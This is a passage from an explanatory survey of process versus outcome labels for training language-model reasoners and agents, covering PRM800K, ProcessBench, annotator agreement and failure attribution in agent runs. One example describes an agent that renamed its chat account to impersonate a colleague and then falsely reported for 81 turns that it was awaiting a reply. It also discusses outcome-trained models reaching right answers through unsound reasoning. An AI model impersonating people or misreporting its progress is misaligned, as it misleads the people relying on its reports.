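# Step-level and trajectory-level negative labels in training language-model reasoners and agents

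## Whole-attempt and step-level failure labels

In language-model training, a negative label marks a model's output as wrong. Many tasks take several steps. A model may work through a mathematics problem line by line, or it may run as an agent, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and reading the result of each action before choosing the next. When such an attempt fails, the trainer can label the whole attempt as negative, or look for the step that went wrong and label that. Labelling whole attempts takes little work, since a program can often compare the final answer with a known one. Labelling steps usually requires a person or another model to read the work.

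A trajectory is one complete attempt, made up of steps. A step is a line of reasoning in a written solution, or one of an agent's turns, including its action. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) applies the term by treating each step as an action and all the text so far as the situation in which the policy acts. A rollout is a continuation that the trainer samples from the policy, starting at some point in an attempt. An outcome label records only whether the whole trajectory succeeded, while a step label records whether one particular step is right.

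Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school problems, marked each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, a verifier, to predict the mark. Uesato and colleagues then paid people to mark individual steps as well. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did the same on harder problems and released about 800,000 step labels as the PRM800K dataset.

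### A wrong solution and its two labels

One of the problems that Lightman and colleagues showed their annotators runs roughly as follows. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is three times its numerator, minus 7. What is the numerator? Suppose a model answers in five steps:

1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. Cross-multiply: 5x = 2(3x − 7).
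4. So 5x = 6x − 7.
5. So x = 7.

In step 4, the model doubles 3x but does not double the 7. The line should read 5x = 6x − 14, which gives x = 14, and 14/35 does equal 2/5. The outcome check compares the model's answer, 7, with 14 and labels the attempt "failed". A first-error label, the most common kind of step-level negative label for written solutions, marks steps 1 to 3 as correct and step 4 as wrong, and leaves step 5 unjudged.

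A whole-attempt failure label leaves more possibilities open than a label marking the first error. Assume that an attempt succeeds only if every step is right. Five steps can be right or wrong in 2⁵ = 32 ways. The label "failed" excludes only the pattern in which all five are right, leaving 31. The label "first error at step 4" leaves 2, because only step 5 is still in doubt. In general, for an attempt of n steps, a failure label leaves 2ⁿ − 1 patterns and a first-error label at step k leaves 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. For a solution of twenty steps, the failure label leaves more than a million patterns.

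The drop from 31 to 2 somewhat overstates how much the step label adds. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) judge prefixes, the opening stretches of an attempt, rather than single steps. A prefix is wrong once it contains an error, and so is every longer prefix. A failed five-step solution then has only five possible patterns, one for each step where the first error could occur, and the first-error label leaves exactly one. For a correct solution, both labels mean that every step is right, a point Lightman and colleagues make in explaining why their annotators stopped at the first mistake. Stopping there also kept the labour comparable to that of labelling whole solutions, since someone without an answer key has to search for a first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct.

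### Three grades of step labelling

Step labels come in three grades of detail: the first error only, a verdict on every step, and a numerical score for every step.

Step 5 shows why annotators stop at the first error. The conclusion x = 7 follows correctly from 5x = 6x − 7, but it is false about the fraction. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give this kind of ambiguity as their reason for asking experts to locate only the earliest error in the 3,400 solutions of their benchmark, *ProcessBench*. Uesato and colleagues also asked annotators only for the first major mistake, which they defined as a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. They then applied a rule that counted every later step as wrong, whereas Lightman and colleagues left later steps unlabeled.

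Labeling every step requires a rule for the steps that follow an error. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts grade each step of 1,000 agent runs as +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (incorrect or harmful). Steps that depend on an earlier mistake also get −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to a subtask that does not depend on it. Under that rule, step 5 of the fraction solution is wrong. The neutral grade covers cases such as a valid web address that returns an error page, for which the agent should not be punished.

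Marking every step matters most when models correct themselves. Suppose the solver continues after step 5, substitutes 7, gets 7/14 = 1/2, notices that this is not 2/5, returns to the expansion and arrives at 14. The attempt now succeeds although it contains a wrong step, and its best steps come after the error. First-error labeling would mark three lines right and the fourth wrong, and leave the recovery unlabeled. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels a later step wrong if it builds on the mistake and right if it repairs the mistake or opens a sound new approach. Models trained to reason at length often backtrack, so for them it is no longer safe to assume that an attempt is good only if every line is good. The count of 31 patterns holds only for solutions without such repairs.

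The most detailed grade gives each step a number. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) describes two kinds of training record. Both list every situation and action, but one gives a reward after each action and the other gives only the total reward at the end. A natural choice for the number is the advantage, which is the change a step makes in the chance of eventual success. Suppose the policy, starting from the problem alone, reaches the correct answer, 14, in 80% of rollouts. The chance is still 80% after step 1, rises to 90% after step 2, and stays there after step 3. Step 4 contains an error that the policy rarely corrects, so the chance drops to 10%. Step 5 ends the attempt in failure.

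| Step | First-error label | Verdict on every step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Denominator is 3x − 7 | right | right | 0 |
| 2. x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | right | right | +0.1 |
| 3. 5x = 2(3x − 7) | right | right | 0 |
| 4. 5x = 6x − 7 | wrong | wrong | −0.8 |
| 5. x = 7 | no label | wrong | −0.1 |

The advantages add up to −0.8, which is the result (0) minus the chance of success at the start (0.8), so they divide that whole difference among the steps.

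A score of this kind does not show whether a step is correct. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, counts a step as correct if it raises the probability of success. By that test, steps 1 and 3 of the fraction solution would not count as correct, though nothing is wrong with them. The score also depends on which policy continues the solution. A policy that always checked its answer would often recover from step 4, so the step would look nearly harmless even though its algebra had not changed. Jia, Fang and colleagues object to rollout-based scores for this reason.

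Step labels can come from annotators or from computation. An annotator who reads step 4 and rejects it adds information that the answer key does not contain. A trainer can also compute step labels without an annotator, by running rollouts from each point and counting how many end in 14. These labels take computing time, but all their information comes from outcome checks, so a gain from using them is not evidence that annotation is worth paying for.

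### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps of an attempt caused its result. A trainer who has only outcome labels faces this problem. Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit-assignment methods, that common reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models give every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same credit. In the fraction solution, they would penalize the correct set-up in steps 1 to 3 as much as the mistake in step 4.

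Given enough attempts, training can still single out the slip, because the set-up will also appear in solutions that reach 14, while 5x = 6x − 7 will appear almost only in failures. The number of attempts needed grows with their length. Zhang puts a single written solution at about 500 tokens for easy problems and more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agent runs take from 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. If one wrong tool call at turn 3 makes a long run fail, the dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

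Lightman and colleagues point out that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so labeling another whole attempt as failed gives the trainer little new information. A label marking the first error in the same attempt still shows how far the model got.

How a trainer assigns blame to steps depends on how it assumes they determine the outcome. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie treat the outcome as a sum of step rewards, so a good step can offset a poor one. Jia, Fang and colleagues compare a solution to a chain, which fails if any link is bad. The chain fits the five-step algebra example better, while an agent that wastes two searches and then finds the right page is closer to the sum.

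### Where an outcome label misleads

So far the outcome label has been vague but true, since the solution did fail. When applied to individual steps, it can also be false. Suppose that in another attempt at the fraction, the model expands step 3 as 5x = 6x + 14 and gets x = −14. It then writes that a numerator should be positive and answers 14, which passes the check. Every step then counts as part of a success, including the sign error and the invented rule about numerators.

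Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged such false positives among their training solutions. Uesato and colleagues measured them as trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call them flawed positives, meaning attempts with a correct answer and at least one logically invalid step. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the ones they found in a small model into six types. In the first, wrong steps reach the right answer by luck, as when a solver cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In the second, the error does not affect the answer, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the problem asks for |x|. In the next three, the solver might generalise from a few cases, divide by x without checking that x is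 not zero, or assume without proof that a triangle is equilateral. The sixth type, the miracle step, is a correct result that appears after muddled work with no derivation.

Miracle steps probably come partly from memorization. Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and checked its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. A correct answer gets the same outcome label whether the model recalled it or derived it.

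In the sample that Zheng and colleagues annotated, the share of right answers whose solutions contained a wrong step rose with difficulty, from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest olympiad set. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students grade DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained on outcome rewards. On 146 competition problems, the models gave the right answer 80.1% of the time and sound reasoning 39.7% of the time. None of their 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems rested on sound reasoning. Ding and colleagues found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of correct attempts by three models. When they trained a model on outcome rewards, its accuracy rose but the flawed share stayed near 30%.

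The problem is clearly real on hard mathematics, but these rates depend partly on how strict the grader is. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error, which is harsh on a solver who was asked only for a number, and Ding and colleagues used a language model as the judge for their count.

Conversely, a failed attempt can consist mostly of good steps, like the fraction solution, which has three sound lines out of five. In the agent runs that Fan and colleagues graded, between 25.5% and 64.3% of the steps in failed runs were correct, depending on the task set, and between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were incorrect. The figures for failed runs may well understate local competence, because the rule about dependent steps turns one early mistake into a string of −1 grades. In all four task sets, failed runs contain several times as many incorrect steps as successful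 ones, so *CUARewardBench* overstates the case when it calls success and step correctness orthogonal.

Whether a trainer should collect step labels depends on sample efficiency, what each kind of label teaches, and whether annotators agree on which step is wrong. Lightman and colleagues expect a model to need fewer labelled attempts to reach a given skill with step labels, because they ease credit assignment. But Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that, if the data cover the relevant steps well, learning from each attempt's total reward is harder only by a factor polynomial in the number of steps. Uesato and colleagues found nearly equal rates of wrong final answers under the two kinds of supervision, but more bad reasoning behind the right answers when they rewarded final answers directly. Zheng and colleagues asked three experts to find the wrong step in each solution, added up to two more when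 the three disagreed, and still had to discard about 30% of the solutions.

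## Marking the first wrong step in a written solution

Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K from solutions to problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. A model derived from GPT-4 wrote each solution with one step per line, and hired annotators labelled the steps in order as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate at that point, and contains only calculations that a reader can easily check. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the answer. Every other step is negative, so even a true statement can be labelled negative if its calculation is too hard to check. In the fraction solution from the previous section, a line that only swapped the two sides of an equation would be neutral, and 5x = 6x − 7 would be negative.

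Annotators could also use the neutral label for doubtful cases, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. This let the researchers decide later whether to count those steps as right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues counted them as right when they trained a judge on PRM800K.

In an early phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, annotators saw several candidate next steps at each point and could write their own if every candidate was bad. The solution then continued from a step they had approved. Many solutions had long runs of neutral steps that got no closer to an answer, and annotators spent much of their time on near-identical alternatives. For the other 95%, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and annotators stopped at the first negative step.

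Annotators could see the correct final answer but no worked solution. Lightman and colleagues thought a worked solution would bias annotators towards one way of solving the problem, while the answer alone could help them clear up their own misunderstandings.

Before joining the main phase, each annotator labelled 30 test questions on which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. Only those who matched these gold labels at least 75% of the time were admitted. The main phase ran in ten rounds, and the researchers mixed another 10 to 20 test problems into each. They used the results to remove annotators whose quality had dropped too far and to write training material on common mistakes. Requiring 75% agreement with the researchers is looser than requiring it between annotators, because two people who each meet the threshold could still disagree with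 each other on half of the questions.

The annotators produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Removing the quality-control labels and the steps that annotators could not judge left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or roughly eleven per solution. Only 14.2% of the solutions reach the right answer. Between rounds, the researchers retrained their reward model and selected the wrong-answer solutions that it rated highest, because it had to be wrong about at least one step in each. Yet 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, because a failed solution usually contributes several approved steps and, in the main phase, at most one negative step.

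Without an answer key, marking the first error takes about as much labour as judging the whole solution, since a reader who rejects a twenty-step proof at step 6 has already found its first error. With an answer key, a program can check the final answer with almost no labour, but a step label still needs a reader. Most MATH problems have such a key, so the step labels in PRM800K took substantial extra labour. Proofs take a lot of labour to label either way. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that labelling all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems took more than 500 hours, about 16 minutes per step.

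### Correcting agreement for chance

Two annotators who each name a first wrong step will sometimes pick the same one by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose they name the same step in 70% of failed solutions, each ten steps long. If each annotator's choices are spread evenly over the ten steps, chance agreement is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10%, and kappa is 0.60/0.90 = 0.67. If errors cluster instead, and both annotators place 40% of first errors at step 3, 30% at step 4, 20% at step 5 and 10% at step 6, chance agreement is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 30%, and the same 70% gives a kappa of 0.40/0.70 = 0.57. Zheng and colleagues found such clustering in ProcessBench, where a large proportion of errors fell in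 the first four steps on the easier problems and in steps two to six on the olympiad ones.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of annotators and allows for missing labels. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference when a label has only two values. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), two physicians independently marked each of 5,763 steps of medical reasoning as right or wrong. They agreed on 84.71% of the steps, but kappa was 0.691, which implies that they would have agreed on about half by chance. Both physicians started from the same machine-proposed labels, which probably raised their agreement.

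### How often annotators name the same step

Annotators agree almost perfectly on where the first mistake is in mechanical tasks. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, released BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 step-by-step answers that Google's PaLM 2 model gave to five kinds of puzzle. For four of the five kinds, at least three people without special expertise read each answer and stopped at the first mistake, such as a sorted list that leaves out a word. Alpha was 0.979 for sorting words alphabetically, 0.984 for multi-step arithmetic, 0.996 for logical deduction and 0.998 for tracking shuffled objects. The researchers chose these puzzles partly because mistakes in them are hard to dispute, so agreement is probably lower on harder material.

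Competition mathematics is much harder to label, even for experts. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise and made them pass an examination. These annotators still worked more slowly and produced worse labels when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions, which Lightman and colleagues had deliberately withheld. A solution stayed in the benchmark only if three of at most five annotators gave the same verdict. The table shows how often the first three agreed.

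| Problem set | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

These percentages overstate how often the annotators agreed, because they leave out the roughly 30% of solutions that the researchers discarded for lack of agreement. With those included, the first three experts were unanimous on about 46% of solutions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may also come from the hardest problems, so the benchmark probably leans towards clear errors.

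Marking the first wrong step is difficult partly because annotators can agree that a solution is wrong but disagree about where. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement on physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing AI models. In a pilot where six annotators read the same 18 solutions, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. The main study compared physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two language models. When both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choice, which works out to a kappa of about 0.43.

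There is less evidence from other fields, and some of it concerns a different task. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge all of the roughly 537 steps in 120 chains of legal reasoning, instead of stopping at the first error.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) keeps expert disagreements in its data. Two or three experts judged each sentence of model-written arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Sentences that only one expert faulted were labeled "ambiguous" and make up 16% of the total in Lojban, 17% in contract law, 20% in surgery and 23% in evidence law. For 191 difficult science questions, experts instead prepared flawed solutions, each with a deliberately clear first error. Even then, a model given both the correct and the flawed solution described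 the same first error as the experts in only 74% of cases.

Annotators can agree on most individual steps and still disagree about many whole solutions. If two annotators agree on 95% of steps and their disagreements fall at random, they will agree on every step of a ten-step solution only about 60% of the time. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), the two annotators' raw agreement on yes-or-no judgements was between 95.0% and 99.9%, yet they disagreed about the soundness of at least one step in 22.9% of the multi-step answers.

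### Why annotators choose different steps

Some disagreements about the first wrong step arise because it is unclear where one step ends and the next begins. Models break lines irregularly, so one solution may be split into many fragments and another into a few dense paragraphs. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to re-split every solution into logically complete steps before annotation. Yeadon and colleagues found that either of two neighbouring steps could often be defended as the first error. In their pilot, agreement rose from 43% to 64% when they counted adjacent steps as a match, though this also makes chance matches more likely.

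Rulebooks also differ on steps that are true but useless. Mishra and colleagues count an "irrelevant premise" as an error even when it is valid and factually correct. Lightman and colleagues would usually call such a step neutral, and Yeadon and colleagues do not count it as an error. Rulebooks differ on gaps in justification too. Pandit and colleagues give no credit for a claim without sufficient support, while Yeadon and colleagues accept an omitted derivation unless the claim is false. Two careful annotators with different rulebooks could therefore mark different first errors in the same solution.

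Exploration was the largest source of disagreement in the physics pilot. Yeadon and colleagues settled on a rule that a solver may try an approach and drop it without penalty, but a false statement made along the way is an error. Long chains of thought make it hard to judge whether dropping an approach was a mistake. For about an eighth of the abandoned approaches they saw, annotators in *ARBOR* (2026) could not tell from the text whether the approach was still viable.

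An annotator must also decide whether to mark the first false step or the step that made the final answer wrong. Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators an example in which step 2 misreads a height of R as 2R, but a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final number. Under their rule, annotators mark step 2, because deciding which error mattered requires a second, less reliable judgement about cause. This rule can label a harmless error. Of the 24 solutions in their data that reached the right answer despite an error, only two had an error that undermined the argument for that answer. In the other 22, the solver repaired the mistake, the mistake concerned a side remark, or it cancelled out.

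The hardest disputes involve errors that become visible only after the step where they were made. Suppose a model is asked how many real solutions x² = 5x has, and it writes (1) "divide both sides by x", (2) "so x = 5" and (3) "so there is one solution". Line 3 is the first plainly false statement, because x = 0 is also a solution, and a hurried annotator marks it. The mistake is in line 1, where the division looks like routine algebra but is valid only if x is not zero, so a careful annotator marks that line.

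Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) formalise this gap in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. For each step i, Iᵢ = 1 if the problem and the earlier steps support it, and Oᵢ = 1 if it is a valid basis for the next step. A reader who only checks backwards flags the first step with Iᵢ = 0. A reader who also looks ahead flags the first step where either value is 0, which is never later and sometimes earlier. In the example, a reader who accepts the division would flag line 3 when only checking backwards, but might flag line 2 when also looking ahead, since x = 5 alone does not justify a count of one.

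Wang and colleagues also prove that no rule based on the I values alone can always find the look-ahead flag, because two solutions can have identical I values and different O values. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions, so they clarify the problem but do not show how common it is. Looking ahead does not determine where the error began either, as line 1 of the example shows.

The method therefore also searches for the step where the inconsistency began. A model proposes several candidate steps, rewrites each one and checks whether the inconsistency disappears. On the 400 grade-school solutions in ProcessBench, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the method found the exact first error in 76.8% of faulty solutions, against 71.0% for checking forwards only. With the stronger DeepSeek-V3.2, it found 80.7%, no better than the same model reading the whole solution once, but it wrongly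 flagged far fewer error-free solutions. In a synthetic addition task, the method scored slightly below forward checking on the shortest problems (98.4 against 99.4) and well above it on the longest (56.5 against 46.6).

The judge in *GPRM* (2026) also uses later steps as evidence about earlier ones. It checks whether a step is correct, whether it still helps solve the problem and whether the steps after it make reasonable use of it. This works on finished solutions, but scoring a step while a model is still writing requires generating the later steps first.

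### How well models find the first error

Language models used to be poor at this task. In 2023, Tyen and colleagues tested five models on BIG-Bench Mistake, using puzzles on which people without special expertise had almost always agreed. The best model, GPT-4, located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.87% of the time.

In late 2024, Zheng and colleagues scored judges on ProcessBench by the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of faulty solutions in which the judge names the exact first wrong step, and the share of sound solutions that it passes. A judge that passes everything therefore gets 0. GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. Judges trained on labels computed from final answers generally did worse than one trained on PRM800K's human step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026)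 still reports an advantage for human step labels on this benchmark.

High scores on ProcessBench did not carry over to proofs. In 2025, Pandit and colleagues used the same scoring on solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad-level problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score steps, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weaker judges marked nearly every step correct. GPT-5 scored highest at 69.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5, although some of the solutions each judged were its own.

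The strongest judges in the 2026 physics study were good at noticing that something was wrong. Without seeing the answer, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and only 4% of the sound ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 77% and 18%. Finding the exact step was harder, and the eight judges, which included much weaker models such as Qwen3-32B, named the right one 26% of the time on average. The rate fell to 20% when Yeadon and colleagues revealed each solution one step at a time.

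Some of these misses may reflect doubtful labels. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the model debate and the final adjudicated label all pointed to the same step, the average rate without the answer was 38%. That subset favours the clearest errors, so 38% is not a corrected estimate for the rest.

Showing the judges the correct answer raised the average for all faulty solutions from 26% to 38%. But it also led them to flag a step after the true first error more often, in 35% of their readings of faulty solutions, up from 21%, as if they were working backwards from the wrong result. The PRM800K annotators also saw the final answer, which could have biased them in a similar way.

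A wrong answer key does more damage. Yeadon and colleagues took faulty solutions and told the judges that each solution's own wrong answer was correct. In 177 cases, a judge had identified the exact first error without seeing any answer. Given the false key, the judge passed the solution in 55% of those cases, compared with 1% when given the true answer. The researchers also gave judges a false key for sound solutions. Of the errors that judges newly reported, 83% were at a step inside the reasoning instead of the conclusion, so a false key can produce false step labels. Stronger judges were also affected. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the faulty solutions when it saw no answer and 19% when it saw the false key. Wrong keys also occur by accident. Of the 99 physics questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

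## Locating the step that made an agent's run fail

A written solution contains almost everything an annotator needs to find its first wrong line. An agent's run also depends on web pages, files, command output and sometimes other agents, so the annotator has to work out what the agent could have known at each step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that searches the web for a fact and doesn't find it. To decide whether the agent made a mistake, an annotator has to go through the browser history and visit each site to check whether the fact was there.

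The logs are also long. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) collected 102 failed attempts by coding agents to fix bugs or add features in real software projects. The average run had 52 steps and nearly 290,000 characters. About three-quarters of that text was tool output, such as directory listings, and most of it had nothing to do with the failure.

Many runs involve a team of agents. In Magentic-One, a system that produced many of the runs discussed below, an orchestrator plans the work and hands tasks to a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. If the orchestrator gives a vague instruction and the web surfer then opens the wrong page, an annotator could fairly blame either. Some agents also check others' work. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier lets it through two steps later, many annotators would mark the first agent's step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant*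 (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marks the verifier's step, because the run could still have recovered until then.

Sometimes the mistake is something the agent failed to do, so no line in the log can be marked as the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The renaming is the strangest step, and sending the message to the wrong person lost the answer, but the agent could also have checked whom it had written to on any of the 81 turns.

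Exploratory steps are also hard to label, because a search that finds nothing is often a sensible move. Fan and colleagues allow for this with a neutral grade. Wang, Xie and Huo told their annotators to count a step as an error only once the agent had settled on a flawed direction, even if some ideas it had tried earlier were wrong. The annotators then had to judge when the agent had settled, which a log may not show clearly.

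### The decisive step, as defined and as labelled

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of failed runs in which each label names one agent and one step. They define the step to look for by a counterfactual. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose an agent made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep every earlier step, let the later steps change accordingly, and call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0, meaning that this one correction turns failure into success. When a run contains several decisive mistakes, the label goes to the earliest:

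t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

The result depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions become correct too. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake of any kind decisive, since correcting it would leave a run with no mistakes, which should succeed. A harmless slip at step 2 would then be labeled decisive instead of a fatal mistake at step 9.

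The alternative is to let the run continue from the corrected state without assuming that the later steps are correct. The judge model in *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the decisive step automatically, takes this approach. But then a run with two independent fatal mistakes may have no decisive step, because repairing either one leaves the other in place.

In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reject the counterfactual test because failures often arise from several compounding errors, and because annotators have no guaranteed correct action to substitute and cannot regenerate the run from that point. Instead, they label every step that was wrong given what came before, was not corrected by a later step, and contributed to the failure.

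Zhang and colleagues kept the counterfactual definition but gave annotators a guideline based on severity. Annotators first choose the agent that made the most serious mistake. They must choose an agent even if none made an obvious mistake. They then pick one of that agent's steps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity can be subtle and even subjective.

The definition and the guideline can lead to different labels. Suppose the orchestrator plans around the wrong year at step 2 and the coder makes a calculation error at step 9. Under the definition, the label is step 2 if correcting it would have made the run succeed. Under the guideline, an annotator who thinks the coder's mistake was worse must choose one of the coder's steps.

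Even without this mismatch, it can be hard to tell which step caused the failure. In one Who&When run that *DeFA* uses as an example, a web surfer retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the resulting count was reported at step 19. The human label is step 16, but an annotator who thought the table was unsuitable would have marked step 12.

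### How three experts labelled 184 failures

Who&When contains 184 failed runs by 127 agent systems on questions people might ask a personal assistant. In 126 of the runs, software assembled a team of agents for each task, and the logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One and have up to 130 steps.

Three experts on AI agents labelled the runs in three rounds. In the first, each took a third of the runs, named the agent and step responsible for each failure, gave a reason, and marked the labels they were unsure of, which were 15% to 30% of the total depending on the annotator. In the second, all three discussed the uncertain labels until they agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. In the third, each expert checked another's labels, and the group discussed discrepancies and relabelled runs where necessary. The annotators spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about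 27 minutes per run.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the experts disagreed when they voted on one another's labels, but only for the doubtful ones, and found some disagreement before discussion. Because only one expert annotated each run in the first round, the procedure does not measure how often two experts working alone would name the same step. The final consensus does not measure this either, since a group that talks until everyone agrees will reach full agreement even if the log is ambiguous about which step caused the failure.

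### Agreement in later datasets

For their TraceElephant dataset, Chen and colleagues labelled the earliest step at which failure became inevitable in 220 failed runs from Magentic-One, a coding agent, and a system that assembles teams automatically. Wang, Xie and Huo kept Zhang and colleagues' definition of the decisive step, and two developers independently labelled all 102 coding runs. For Fan and colleagues' AgentProcessBench, two experts independently graded every step of each run.

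For the MP-Bench dataset, described in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts each read all 289 runs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. The experts had between five and more than ten years of experience in AI. The researchers kept all the marks and did not ask the experts to reconcile them.

| Study | What annotators labelled | When agreement was taken | Agreement |
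|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One agent and one step per run | Before discussion, on doubtful labels only | No overall figure |
| Chen and colleagues | One agent and one step per run | Before discussion | Alpha 0.72 for the agent, 0.64 for the step |
| Wang, Xie and Huo | One step per coding run | Before discussion | Kappa 0.78 |
| Fan and colleagues | A grade of +1, 0 or −1 for every step | Before discussion | 89.1%, kappa 0.767 |
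| In and colleagues | Any number of steps per run | No discussion took place | Experts differ in up to about 60% of cases |

These results are not directly comparable. Wang, Xie and Huo started with 500 runs and removed those with unclear tasks or with tests that checked for unstated requirements. They then dropped 262 of the remaining 364 because more than one test had failed, which may reflect several separate mistakes. They also used only single-agent systems, which removes the question of which agent to blame. Their kappa of 0.78 was therefore measured on runs selected partly for having one identifiable cause.

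Chen and colleagues say they divided the runs evenly among three annotators. Alpha requires at least two labels for the same run, so it is unclear how many runs their figures cover.

Fan and colleagues measured agreement on single steps, which, as with written solutions, can be high even when people disagree about where a run first went wrong. The annotators also saw official solutions and grades from three language models, because a pilot had shown poor consistency on the harder tasks. To check whether the models' grades had influenced the annotators, a separate group regraded 100 runs without seeing those grades and matched the original human grades on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the references probably helped the annotators more than they biased them. The final human grades matched each model's only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, so the annotators were not just copying.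 But the five-point drop from 89.1% means the models' grades may still have had some influence.

The MP-Bench figure looks the worst, partly because it seems to leave out the steps that no expert marked. Among the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. On these steps alone, a pair of experts would disagree about 56% of the time on average, which is close to the reported maximum of 60%. Unmarked steps are probably the majority in a long run, so including them would raise agreement considerably. Some of the disagreement may also arise because some experts are stricter and mark more steps than others.

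*LongRCA Bench* (2026) measures how far apart annotators' chosen steps were, which the MP-Bench shares do not show. Its runs are long and took annotators 30 to 40 minutes each. The median gap between two annotators' choices was 5 steps, and the middle half of the gaps ranged from 0 to 46. Only 31 of the 185 pairs of labels that did not match exactly (16.8%) were within five steps of each other, so unclear boundaries between neighbouring steps cannot explain most of the disagreement, although they explained some of it in the physics solutions. The median gap and this percentage together imply that annotators chose the same step in roughly 40% to 50% of cases.

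### Whether one step is to blame

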